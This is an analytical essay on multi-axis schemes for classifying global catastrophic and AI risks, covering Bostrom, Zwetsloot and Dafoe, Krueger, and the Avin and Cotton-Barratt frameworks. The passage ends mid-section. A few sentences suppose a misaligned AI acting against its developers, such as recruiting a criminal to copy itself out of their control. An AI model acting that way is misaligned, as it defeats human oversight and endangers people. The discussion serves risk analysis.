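# Multi-axis schemes for classifying global catastrophic and AI risks

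## Risk classifications and the limits of a single axis

A risk classification groups possible harms by the features they share. Researchers have built many such schemes for global catastrophic risks, which could kill a large part of humanity or cripple civilization worldwide, and more recently for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Definitions of a global catastrophe differ in how severe the harm must be. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, refers to a loss of between 10 and 25 per cent of the world's population. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. An existential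 risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or never recovers.

Early writers on global catastrophic risks, among them physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb, usually traced the effects of a single hazard. For example, nuclear war starts fires, soot from the fires blocks the sun, and harvests fail. Sundaram and Mani describe a later shift towards treating risk as a property of complex, connected systems in which several causes combine. This makes classification harder, because naming one cause is no longer enough to label a risk, and somebody has to decide which features of a case matter.

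People classify risks mainly to find ones that everybody has overlooked and to match risks to interventions. A scheme that sets out the possibilities in advance serves the first purpose by showing where nobody has looked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks), serves the second by grouping pathways to harm that similar measures can address. The two purposes can favour different schemes, because many fine distinctions help in finding overlooked risks, while planning requires only one group for each distinct intervention.

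### Lists, grids and trees

The simplest classification is a list. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 lists nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani say the criteria for choosing these hazards are unclear. Without clear criteria, readers cannot tell what is missing. The entries also overlap, since an engineered pandemic is both a pandemic and a threat from an emerging technology.

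An axis is one question the classifier asks of every case, with a fixed set of possible answers. "Does the hazard come from human activity?" is an axis with two answers. ÓhÉigeartaigh used it in a 2025 study that Sundaram and Mani summarize. He classed volcanoes, space weather and asteroids as natural hazards, and climate change, biological agents, nuclear war and AI as hazards from human activity. He judged that the natural hazards had low existential potential, and found enough uncertainty about the others to warrant work on prevention.

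The categories on an axis are exhaustive if every possible case fits at least one of them, and mutually exclusive if no case fits more than one. The UIA encyclopedia entry *Typology* includes both requirements in its definition, and adds that the types need include only features significant for the problem in question. The addition matters because the two formal requirements are easy to meet. "Asteroids" and "everything else" form an exhaustive and mutually exclusive scheme, but the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell warn that an exhaustive scheme can be useless.

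A grid combines several axes. Suppose the axes are how many people could cause the harm (one, a few, millions), whether they want it (wanted, foreseen but unwanted, unforeseen), and how much warning there would be (hours, months, years). Each combination of answers, one from each axis, is a cell. Three axes with three answers each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells, and a fourth axis of the same size would bring the number to 81. If the answers on each axis are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, every risk fits in exactly one cell. Some cells will have no known case, either because the combination is impossible or because nobody has thought of an example yet. Finding out which can reveal new risks. Political scientists often use such grids, and Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012), in *Putting Typologies to Work*, defend them as tools for forming concepts and for measurement.

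A decision tree also uses several questions, but in a fixed order, and each answer determines whether another question follows. If there are five yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" ends the sorting while a "no" leads to the next question, the tree has six outcomes. A grid using the same five questions has 2⁵ = 32 cells. The tree is quicker to use and gives each case a single result, but that result can depend on the order of the questions. A case that would get a "yes" on two questions stops at the earlier one, so the later "yes" is never recorded.

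### Capability distribution

Capability distribution is the axis that asks how many actors could cause devastation and what incentives they have to do so. It comes from Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world order changes. In the present order, states cannot reliably stop every individual from acting, no institution can reliably solve conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely. A small number of people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and the classification does not depend on it. It has four kinds of vulnerability:

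- Easy mass destruction: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want devastation bring it about. Bostrom's example is a world where anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Destructive incentives for powerful actors: some actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have reasons to act in ways that do so. An example is a nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed.
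- Accumulating small harms: a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that greenhouse gases warm it by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.
- Hidden danger: a technology carries a risk that nobody has recognized, and even well-coordinated and responsible people would go ahead with it. A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter would be such a case.

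The axis combines how easy it is to cause destruction with how much destruction results. Bostrom doubts that civilization would be at risk if a semi-skilled team of five could build one small nuclear device in a year, but it would be at risk if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions. He also distinguishes rare motives from common ones. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would hardly matter while only ten people had the means, but if everyone in a world of eight billion had the means, 8,000 people would be both willing and able to do it.

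The distinction affects which remedies would work. Bostrom looks to preventive policing against easy mass destruction, in the extreme case through constant surveillance of everybody. He looks to global governance strong enough to bind states as the remedy for powerful actors' incentives. Making a few governments more peaceable could also remove much of the danger of a first strike, but he estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require for catastrophe, and the answer could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of people lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it would make a difference only if the required number fell within that interval, which is 10 per cent of a range of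 three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six.

But the axis also merges cases that planners would want to separate. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom imagines a similar error about whether the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In one version, the scientists put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent and need ten more years of study to settle the question, but their leaders fear a German bomb and test anyway. Although nobody wants the harm, Bostrom classes this accident with the deliberate first strike, under destructive incentives for powerful actors, because rivalry explains why the leaders went ahead.

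The two cases have little in common besides rivalry. Submarines that survive a first strike remove the reward for attacking but do nothing to prevent ignition. Ten years of physics research could settle whether a test would ignite the atmosphere, and if it certainly would, every government would lose its reason to test. No amount of physics research would make a first strike less tempting. Bostrom could answer that strong global governance would deal with both, which is fair at his level of generality. But anyone deciding whether to pay for calculations or submarines still has to know whether someone intends the harm.

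### Causal source

The causal source axis classifies risks by what causes them. Discussions of AI long divided these causes into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, and accident as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. For example, forging a video to disrupt an election is misuse, while a self-driving car hitting someone because it misreads the road is an accident.

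Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They add a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and circumstances around a technology rather than from a single malfunction or malicious user. Their test is whether the danger would drop if one agent behaved better, such as a less malicious user or a more careful engineer. If the risk is structural, the danger would stay roughly the same.

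Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the idea with the railways of 1914. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that many of them saw as defensive. The trains ran as their builders intended. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing its arsenal would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

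Variants of this three-way division remain in use. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) and systemic risk to find points for intervention. Shah and colleagues use four areas. They split accidents into misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that harm will follow. The other two areas are misuse and structural risk.

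The causal axis also groups together risks that need different remedies. An individual releasing an engineered pathogen and a government ordering a surprise attack for economic gain are both misuse. Bostrom suggests background checks in laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers to reduce the first risk. These measures would not help against the second, because the attacking government would be the one enforcing them. Arms agreements and an authority that can hold states to them would help. The remedies may even conflict. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on those states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own populations, and he thinks it as plausible as not that more domestic surveillance would on balance worsen the danger between states.

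### Krueger's objection to accident and misuse

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, asked others to stop dividing existential risk from AI into accidents and misuse, at least without caveats. He argues that "accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He expects cases in between, where somewhat selfish people accept a bit of existential risk for a large personal benefit and the industry's incentives reward them for it. He compares the problem to climate change and thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

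In the argument that followed, Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but he still worried that talking about accidents leads people to think more careful developers are the whole solution, when incentives push developers to be less careful.

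The better reply is that different kinds of risk call for different measures. A commenter called zeshen compared AI to guns. Better safety protocols prevent somebody from mistaking a real gun for a prop, legislation and security reduce school shootings, and better international relations reduce the use of guns in war. Krueger allowed that the distinction may help in some very limited contexts, but thought AI a poor match for guns. The work of Shah and colleagues supports the same point without the analogy. They counter misuse by restricting access, watching for hostile users and protecting the model from theft. They counter misalignment by improving oversight during training and then treating the finished system as an untrusted insider. Treating misuse and misalignment as one problem would also hide a trade-off described in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025),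 which argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle an approach need not do so.

This reply defends the distinction between accident and misuse, but not the claim that every risk is one or the other, which Krueger says is his main target. He seems right to reject that claim. Steven Byrnes, who defended the word "accident" at length in the same discussion, conceded the point with the example of a war in which both sides use AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. The two sides need not count as bad actors, and their AI systems do only what their designers asked.

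Adding structure as a third answer covers such a case, but the answers then overlap. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes. Because of such overlap, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, and conclude that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Krueger recommends their post as a primer, though his own claim about the large majority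 requires structure to be a category with clear boundaries.

The categories overlap because accident and misuse depend on whether anybody intended the harm, while structure depends on whether incentives pushed people towards it. If intent and incentives are recorded separately, every case has one value for each. The Uber crash was unintended and happened under pressure. A first strike out of fear is intended and also happens under pressure, while a lone attacker with a pathogen acts with intent but without pressure. It is also useful to distinguish more than two levels of intent. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post sets out a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Krueger's developers belong in the middle of that scale, which neither accident nor misuse covers.

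### When a further axis earns its place

A further axis is worth adding when it separates cases that call for different action. Finer distinctions alone do not justify one, because any added axis allows them. Crossing Bostrom's four kinds of risk with accident, misuse and structure gives twelve cells, and another axis with three values gives thirty-six. Each added axis also requires another judgement, which gives the classifier another chance to get a case wrong.

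Causal source and capability distribution are each worth adding to the other, because each separates cases that call for different responses. Causal source separates the first strike from the ignited atmosphere, and capability distribution separates the lone attacker from the government. The severity axis that Grey and Segerie put beside their causes can also be worth adding, because people can learn from a local failure and correct it, but not from extinction. An axis for the decade in which a technology was invented would split the cases just as finely but would probably not change what anybody does.

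How finely to divide risks depends on who is acting on them. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, partly because an AI developer can do little about them alone. A single category for these risks may be enough for a developer, but a government would have to divide it further because, as Shah and colleagues say, structural risks often each need a tailored approach.

A scheme can also pass the test if its categories overlap. A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues would apply the measures for both. Overlap is a bigger problem for counting, such as working out what share of risks comes from misuse or how many pairs of cases a scheme separates, because the result depends on where each mixed case goes.

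## Sorting global catastrophes by damaged system, spread and failed prevention

Capability distribution and causal source classify a catastrophe by who could cause it and whether anybody meant to. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead sorts each scenario by which system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people failed to prevent it. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that nobody had a method for surveying severe risks across disciplines. A 2024 anthology reprinted the paper without updates and credits it with framing much of the centre's research (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024).

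The worked example is a large asteroid impact. The impact raises a cloud of dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system fails. The food system is the critical system, the movement of the dust is the spread mechanism, and the lack of any technology to deflect the asteroid is the prevention failure.

A scenario can fall into several categories on each axis, so it can occupy several cells. For example, a pandemic can spread through the air and through airports, which places it under two spread mechanisms.

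### Critical systems

A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit would sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in seven groups, from lowest to highest: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The higher groups rely on the lower ones. For example, people need working organs, and organs need working cells. Food and health systems, near the top, keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. A breakdown at this level can do harm well beyond the system itself, for example if a long failure of water and electricity leads to social unrest.

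Many entries in the biogeochemical group come from research on planetary boundaries, which tries to establish how far people can disturb the Earth's natural processes before the environment that supports them becomes unstable. Avin and colleagues suggest that experts could set similar safe limits for every critical system. Until then, most of the thresholds the definition depends on are unknown, so anyone using the scheme has to judge whether a disturbance is large enough to count.

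They also recommend studying smaller collapses in the past. By their account, the people of Easter Island cut down too many palms to make canoes, which damaged the island's plant growth and food chains until its food system failed. The first axis can cover gradual damage like this as well as sudden damage from an asteroid.

### Spread mechanisms

A regional crop failure needs a spread mechanism to become a global catastrophe. Avin and colleagues sort these mechanisms into natural processes on a global scale, replicators, and human networks. The natural processes include asteroid impacts big enough to affect the whole planet directly, and the movement of air and water, which carries dust and toxins. Replicators, which make copies of themselves, include bacteria, viruses, computer worms, and ideas that encourage people to pass them on. Human networks include air travel and digital communication.

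These mechanisms often work together. A virus that infects several species of fish would spread much faster if an ocean current carried it, and a human disease spreads faster through airports. A cyberattack could shut down hospitals, mines and power plants in quick succession, and it would reach more of them if a worm spread it. Classifying spread separately from the damaged system is useful because the remedies differ. Closing airports would slow an infection but not a dust cloud.

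Access to information is harder to place because the means of causing harm spread before any harm does. People all over the world can now obtain designs and instructions, including those for do-it-yourself biology. Avin and colleagues fear that this could lead to the accidental or malicious release of a home-made pathogen, or to geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) by one party acting alone. Instructions for a pathogen spread first, and the pathogen spreads by infection only after someone follows them. The axis puts both kinds of spread together, although restricting publication would address the first and quarantine the second. Bostrom's capability distribution covers only the first kind.

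### Prevention failures

The third axis covers the human and institutional failures that let a threat arise or go unchecked. Avin and colleagues distinguish four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and supra-institutional, meaning beyond any one institution. Individuals may lack skill or misjudge a risk. Institutions may have poor incentives or too few staff. At the supra-institutional level, political conflicts and competing ideas of justice can stop countries from cooperating or sharing the costs of prevention, and monitoring and enforcement may be weak. Avin and colleagues model this axis on the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which 187 UN member states adopted in 2015 mainly to address natural disasters. They do not claim that their list of failures is exhaustive or that its categories are mutually exclusive.

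The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan illustrates several levels of failed prevention. The authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote nuclear technology, and people moved between the industry and its regulator. Avin and colleagues conclude that this arrangement was bound to produce conflicts of interest and a regulator that served the industry. Groupthink made the problem worse. More careful individuals would have helped, but the authorities would still have had both jobs.

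Ordinary disaster policy relies heavily on measures taken after a disaster, such as compensating victims and rebuilding to a better standard. Avin and colleagues consider this inadequate for threats that leave little time to react and no second chance. They also found prevention uneven. When they wrote, the World Health Organization and an active research community already worked on natural pandemics, while the institutions for emerging technologies were only starting to form.

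### Eight scenarios and six remedies

Avin and colleagues combine the first two axes in a table of critical systems against spread mechanisms. Letters stand for eight scenarios: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponized AI, and geoengineering termination shock, in which the planet warms rapidly because people suddenly stop cooling it artificially. A letter appears in a cell if the scenario would probably undermine that system through that mechanism. Each cell's colour shows how many letters it contains, from grey for none to red for three or more.

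A second table places six remedies on the same two axes: asteroid deflection, more resilient digital systems, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. Darker green means more remedies apply. Readers can compare the two tables to look for cells that several scenarios threaten and no remedy covers, or for a remedy that helps against several scenarios.

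The authors chose the eight scenarios because they were familiar and plausible and included both natural and human causes. A grey cell therefore means only that none of these eight scenarios fits there. The authors hope that researchers will explore these neglected combinations and find risks nobody has thought of, though they admit that even a complete search would not rule out surprises.

The red cells also need careful interpretation, because their colour depends on how the scenarios are divided. Listing comets separately from asteroids, or accidental nuclear war separately from deliberate nuclear war, would have darkened some cells without any change in the danger. The counts are useful for finding connections, but they do not measure how much risk each cell contains.

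### Lost sunlight and the food supply

Avin and colleagues find their main connection between asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war. These have very different causes, but all three could greatly reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. Crops would fail during a "winter" lasting several years, which could cause mass starvation. If hazards were simply listed, the three would be left to astronomers, volcanologists and arms-control experts, who might never discover that they needed the same emergency plan.

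Producing food without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, whereas asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each address only one of these. Avin and colleagues cite *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2015), a book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce on this kind of preparation. They conclude that food policy may deserve more attention than it first seemed to, but they do not reject disarmament or deflection.

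Current institutions make such a remedy easy to overlook. Sundaram and Mani report that governments usually govern catastrophic risks hazard by hazard, and that governance of the shared vulnerabilities is much less clear. An official assigned only to nuclear war would see just one of the reasons for investing in emergency food. The UN also gives the three sunlight-blocking hazards very unequal attention. The literature review *What could go wrong?* describes a search of the UN's digital library by Boyd and Wilson (2020), in which nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential risk, while super-eruptions received little or no attention.

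Avin and colleagues warn, however, that a remedy relevant to several risks is not necessarily a priority. Its value also depends on how probable the risks are, how well the remedy works and what it costs. If scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* and would kill *Lᵢ* people, and a remedy would save a fraction *eᵢ* of them, the expected number of lives saved is the sum of *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ* × *eᵢ* over all scenarios. A remedy relevant to more scenarios has more terms above zero in this sum, but those terms may still be tiny.

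A measure that covers several risks can add little over one that covers only the largest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that this century a nuclear winter has a chance of 1 in 100, a sunlight-blocking eruption 1 in 1,000 and an asteroid winter 1 in 100,000, and that each would starve 2 billion people. Emergency food that saved half of them would save about 11 million lives in expectation. Disarmament that halved the chance of nuclear war would save 10 million from starvation, as well as people who would have died in the explosions. Nearly all the food programme's value comes from feeding people in a nuclear winter, and disarmament would be the better choice if the two cost the same.

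Real estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. Sundaram and Mani report that Cassidy and Mani (2022) put the chance of a civilization-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, compared with the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10,000. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a much more severe outcome. Still, the value of emergency food depends greatly on the frequency of eruptions severe enough to require it.

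*What could go wrong?* concludes from the scheme that the food system is especially vulnerable to many global catastrophes. This result comes partly from how the axis works, because food production relies on the climate, ecosystems and utilities, so damage to any of these can also count as damage to food. That dependence is real, which makes the result useful for planning, but a hierarchy with food near the top was always likely to show many threats to it. *What could go wrong?* also reports that Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh came to a similar conclusion in 2025, that cascading failures of power and food supplies might be more dangerous to human survival than most single disasters. He co-wrote the 2018 scheme, so this is not independent confirmation.

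### The missing third table

Avin and colleagues never published a table with all three axes. They say that it is possible in principle but difficult in practice, because prevention failures divide the scenarios much more finely. The first table has only one letter for a natural pandemic. For disaster policy, a pandemic that emerged because of underinvestment in monitoring animal diseases is clearly different from one that began with an accidental release from a research laboratory. The tabulated axes cannot separate them:

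| Axis | Pandemic after poor monitoring of animals | Pandemic after a laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Human anatomy, among others | The same |
| Spread mechanism | Biological replication, human networks, air and water | The same |
| Prevention failure | Too little investment in veterinary surveillance | Lapses of skill or judgement, poor incentives, too few staff, weak monitoring and enforcement |

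Seven groups of systems, three groups of spread mechanisms and four levels of failure make only 84 cells. The bigger obstacle is that one accident can involve several failures. Just five possible failures give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of one or more, so the eight scenarios could become 248. For a catastrophe that has not happened, somebody would also have to judge which combinations are plausible.

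This gap is serious because only the third axis shows a government whether to fund veterinarians or laboratory inspectors. Avin and colleagues expected a full table to show which failures, such as poor communication about risks, recur across many scenarios. They proposed that experts write short summaries of the evidence in their fields, which editors would combine and update, much as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* does. The 2024 reprint still has only the two original tables.

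The example also shows a weakness in the list of scenarios. Avin and colleagues treat a laboratory accident as a subcategory of natural pandemic, though it hardly counts as one. The words "natural" and "bioengineered" classify pandemics by cause, but the scheme has no axis for cause. It therefore does not separate an accidental nuclear war from a deliberate one. Both could block the sun in the same way, and intent would affect the classification only indirectly, through the safeguards that failed.

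### Cases that fit badly

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their critical systems overlap. Ocean acidity, for example, affects ecosystems directly but is also closely connected with the water, carbon and sulphur cycles. As with other overlapping categories, the main problem is double counting, because one disturbance can affect several cells in the coloured tables and make a scenario look broader than it is.

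AI fits poorly for a different reason. The paper mentions both accidents with advanced AI and its use as a weapon, but its eight scenarios include only the weapon. A misaligned AI system might disrupt power supplies, release a pathogen or copy itself across computer networks. If classifiers marked every system it could damage, its letter would appear across much of the table and give little guidance. It would be more useful to classify how people lost control of it, but that belongs to the axis with no table.

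AI can also contribute to a catastrophe without causing the final damage. If AI led to war by weakening nuclear deterrence, in the way Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, the table would record nuclear war but omit AI's role, which someone trying to prevent the war would want to know about.

Climate change is not one of the eight scenarios either, though it can contribute to ecosystem collapse and lead governments to try geoengineering. The first axis can record the systems that climate change damages, but the spread axis is less helpful. Although "natural dispersal" correctly describes how greenhouse gases travel through the air, they come from countless sources, so there is no local failure to contain before it spreads.

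Some dangers don't belong to a particular scenario. A 2024 horizon scan by Dal Prá and colleagues, summarized in *What could go wrong?*, includes governments too indebted to provide services or respond to disasters, and declining trust in institutions. These would make all eight scenarios worse. Avin and colleagues' scheme could include them as prevention failures, but only after someone had chosen a threat that the government would fail to prevent.

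### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) give such conditions a more central place in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They presented their ideas at the 2016 Cambridge conference where Avin and colleagues presented *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*. A "boring apocalypse" is a slow or indirect route to disaster, made up of problems that may not seem to merit much attention individually. Liu, Lauta and Maas think such routes could be more probable than a single overwhelming event, but this is a conjecture and seems hard to test.

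They write existential risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the number, extent and nature of the points where hazard and vulnerability meet. The formula multiplies the three, so taken literally, halving vulnerability reduces risk as much as halving the hazard. Nobody has units for these quantities at the scale of global catastrophes, so the formula's practical use is as a reminder that planners can reduce vulnerability or exposure as well as remove the hazard.

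Liu and colleagues also divide vulnerabilities and exposures by origin. Ontological ones follow from human nature or from humanity's position in space and time, such as people's need for food or the Earth's location in the path of asteroids. Passive ones result from a lack of action, such as having no plan for feeding people after a loss of harvests. Active ones result from insufficient or badly chosen action. Intentional ones exist because somebody wanted them, as when a state leaves its cities undefended to reassure a nuclear rival.

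This distinction covers cases that Avin and colleagues' third axis misses. The need to eat is not a prevention failure, and neither is the decision to leave cities undefended, because the government intended that result. The distinction also affects what can be done, since people can correct an oversight but can only adapt to an ontological vulnerability. Addressing an intentional vulnerability requires changing the minds of those who benefit from it.

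Liu and colleagues worry about technical solutions that look complete. Faster vaccine production or funding for AI safety research may be indispensable, but politicians could also use them to avoid more difficult changes. The same worry applies to producing food without sunlight, which would reduce starvation after a nuclear war. If it led leaders to regard such a war as survivable, they might put less effort into preventing it. Emergency food may still be worth developing, but an assessment of its benefits should account for its effect on the likelihood of war.

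Their discussion of AI shows that the three factors are not independent. AI surveillance could reduce a hazard by finding people who are trying to engineer a pandemic, but it could also give a totalitarian regime accurate information about whom to repress. Automation, cyberattacks and propaganda might cause enough public distrust to produce rushed regulation or weaken international cooperation, which would make unrelated risks such as climate change harder to manage. None of these effects would appear on Avin and colleagues' first two axes until a critical system failed.

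### Risk from the global system

Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that the connected system of economies, states and technologies creates much of the danger. They divide its contribution into hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes a catastrophe much larger than the hazard's direct impact. In March 2021, for example, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and caused billions of dollars in lost trade. A latent risk is one that people create now but that only later conditions activate.

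Amplification resembles spread but is broader. Avin and colleagues look for how damage reaches the rest of the world. Arnscheidt and colleagues also include reactions that increase the damage, such as countries restricting food exports when prices rise, which usually raises prices further. They point out that connections can also reduce small shocks, because trade can make up for a regional shortage. Connected regions are therefore less likely to fail individually, although any failure is more likely to affect them all. Listing human networks only as routes for damage could encourage governments to cut links that people would need in an emergency.

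A latent risk can arise long before it causes harm. Avin and colleagues include geoengineering termination shock in their table, but the shock is the last stage of a risk that begins when people start cooling the planet without any guarantee that they can continue. A war or economic collapse decades later could stop the cooling and cause rapid warming. Classifying only the shock leaves out the decision to start cooling, which is when the shock is easiest to prevent.

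These objections show that Avin and colleagues' scheme is incomplete, but they do not supply a replacement. Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk are parts of an explanation, and a single catastrophe can involve all four, so they do not separate cases as a list of critical systems does. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that their emphasis on the whole system can obscure the responsibility of particular actors. They regard their framework as complementary to earlier ones, including Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's, which divides defences against extinction into prevention, response and resilience.

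### Later use of the scheme

Later researchers have mostly adopted the general approach of following damage through connected systems, but have not filled in the original table. Sundaram and Mani describe Blong's 2021 study of sea-level rise, a large eruption, a pandemic and a geomagnetic storm as an application of this approach. Blong separates the physical, socio-economic and cultural effects of each event, then considers how they combine. Also in 2021, Beard and colleagues applied similar ideas to climate change. They described "global systems death spirals", in which reversing the damage or adapting to it requires more energy and resources than societies can provide.

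Much of this work comes from people at or close to the Cambridge centre. Sundaram and Mani work there, and Avin was one of Beard's co-authors. So the reported uses show that the scheme has influenced one research community, but they are weak evidence that planners elsewhere find it useful.

A 2021 study of volcanoes by Mani and colleagues is the best evidence that the axes can change a conclusion. They use Liu and colleagues' idea of existential vulnerabilities to look for "pinch points" where volcanoes lie close to several important systems, such as shipping lanes and undersea cables. A moderate eruption there could have global effects without darkening the sky, because the damage would spread through human networks rather than through the atmosphere as in a super-eruption. Producing food without sunlight would help after a super-eruption, but preparing for a moderate one would require spare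 cables and alternative shipping routes.

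## Sorting extinction risks by origin, growth and final reach

Avin and colleagues' spread axis covers one stage of a catastrophe, the growth of a local failure into a global one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) has a separate axis for each of three stages: how a catastrophe starts, how it reaches global scale and how it reaches everyone. It covers only human extinction risks, not other outcomes that would permanently limit humanity's future.

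Harmful events happen all the time, yet hardly any of them threaten the survival of the species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this by three layers of defence, one for each stage:

- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. People tend to notice harmful activities and discourage them.
- Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe becomes global. It includes advance preparations that limit the damage as well as emergency work.
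- Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. People live all over the planet, some go months without outside contact or have years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild.

Each axis corresponds to one layer of defence, and its categories are the different ways a risk can get past that layer. Avin and colleagues list 45 critical systems, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disregard which system fails because they want each category to point to a policy. They admit that the layers have no sharp boundaries.

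### How a catastrophe starts

A natural risk, such as an asteroid or an unusually deadly natural pandemic, begins outside human control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide all other risks by how many people it takes to trigger them, and by what those people know and intend:

| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unforeseen | Unseen risk, such as a physics experiment with an unsuspected danger | Latent risk, such as fossil-fuel use if the climate is far more sensitive than expected |
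| Harm foreseen but not intended | Accident risk, such as a nuclear war that starts from a fault or human error | Commons risk, such as a failure to act together against global warming |
| Harm intended | Malicious risk, such as terrorists releasing an engineered virus | Conflict risk, such as war or genocide |

The line between few and many lies somewhere around 100,000 to 1 million people. That is vague, but according to the paper, most plausible risks fall well below or well above it, because they need either a small group, such as a company or military unit, or something like the population of a major power. Knowledge and intention are strictly separate questions, but the paper puts them on one scale because nobody can intend a harm without being aware of it.

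In this scheme, an accident risk is one that people foresaw, which is the opposite of what Krueger thought the word "accident" suggests. A latent risk is a harm that many people cause without knowing it, usually because the effects are indirect or delayed. Arnscheidt and colleagues use "latent risk" differently.

This axis separates the two cases that Bostrom's capability distribution merges. The bomb test that goes ahead despite a known chance of igniting the atmosphere is an accident risk, while the deliberate first strike is a conflict risk, or a malicious one if very few people are involved. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fail-safe designs and insurance against accidents, and institutions for cooperation against conflict. For unseen risks they suggest regularly searching for new dangers, because people can't design safeguards against dangers they haven't thought of.

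### How it grows

On the second axis, a risk is large if the damage is already enormous when people could first respond. The standard example is an asteroid strike. Other risks are classified by how the damage grows. A leverage risk grows in a few huge steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows in many moderate steps, like an epidemic passing from person to person.

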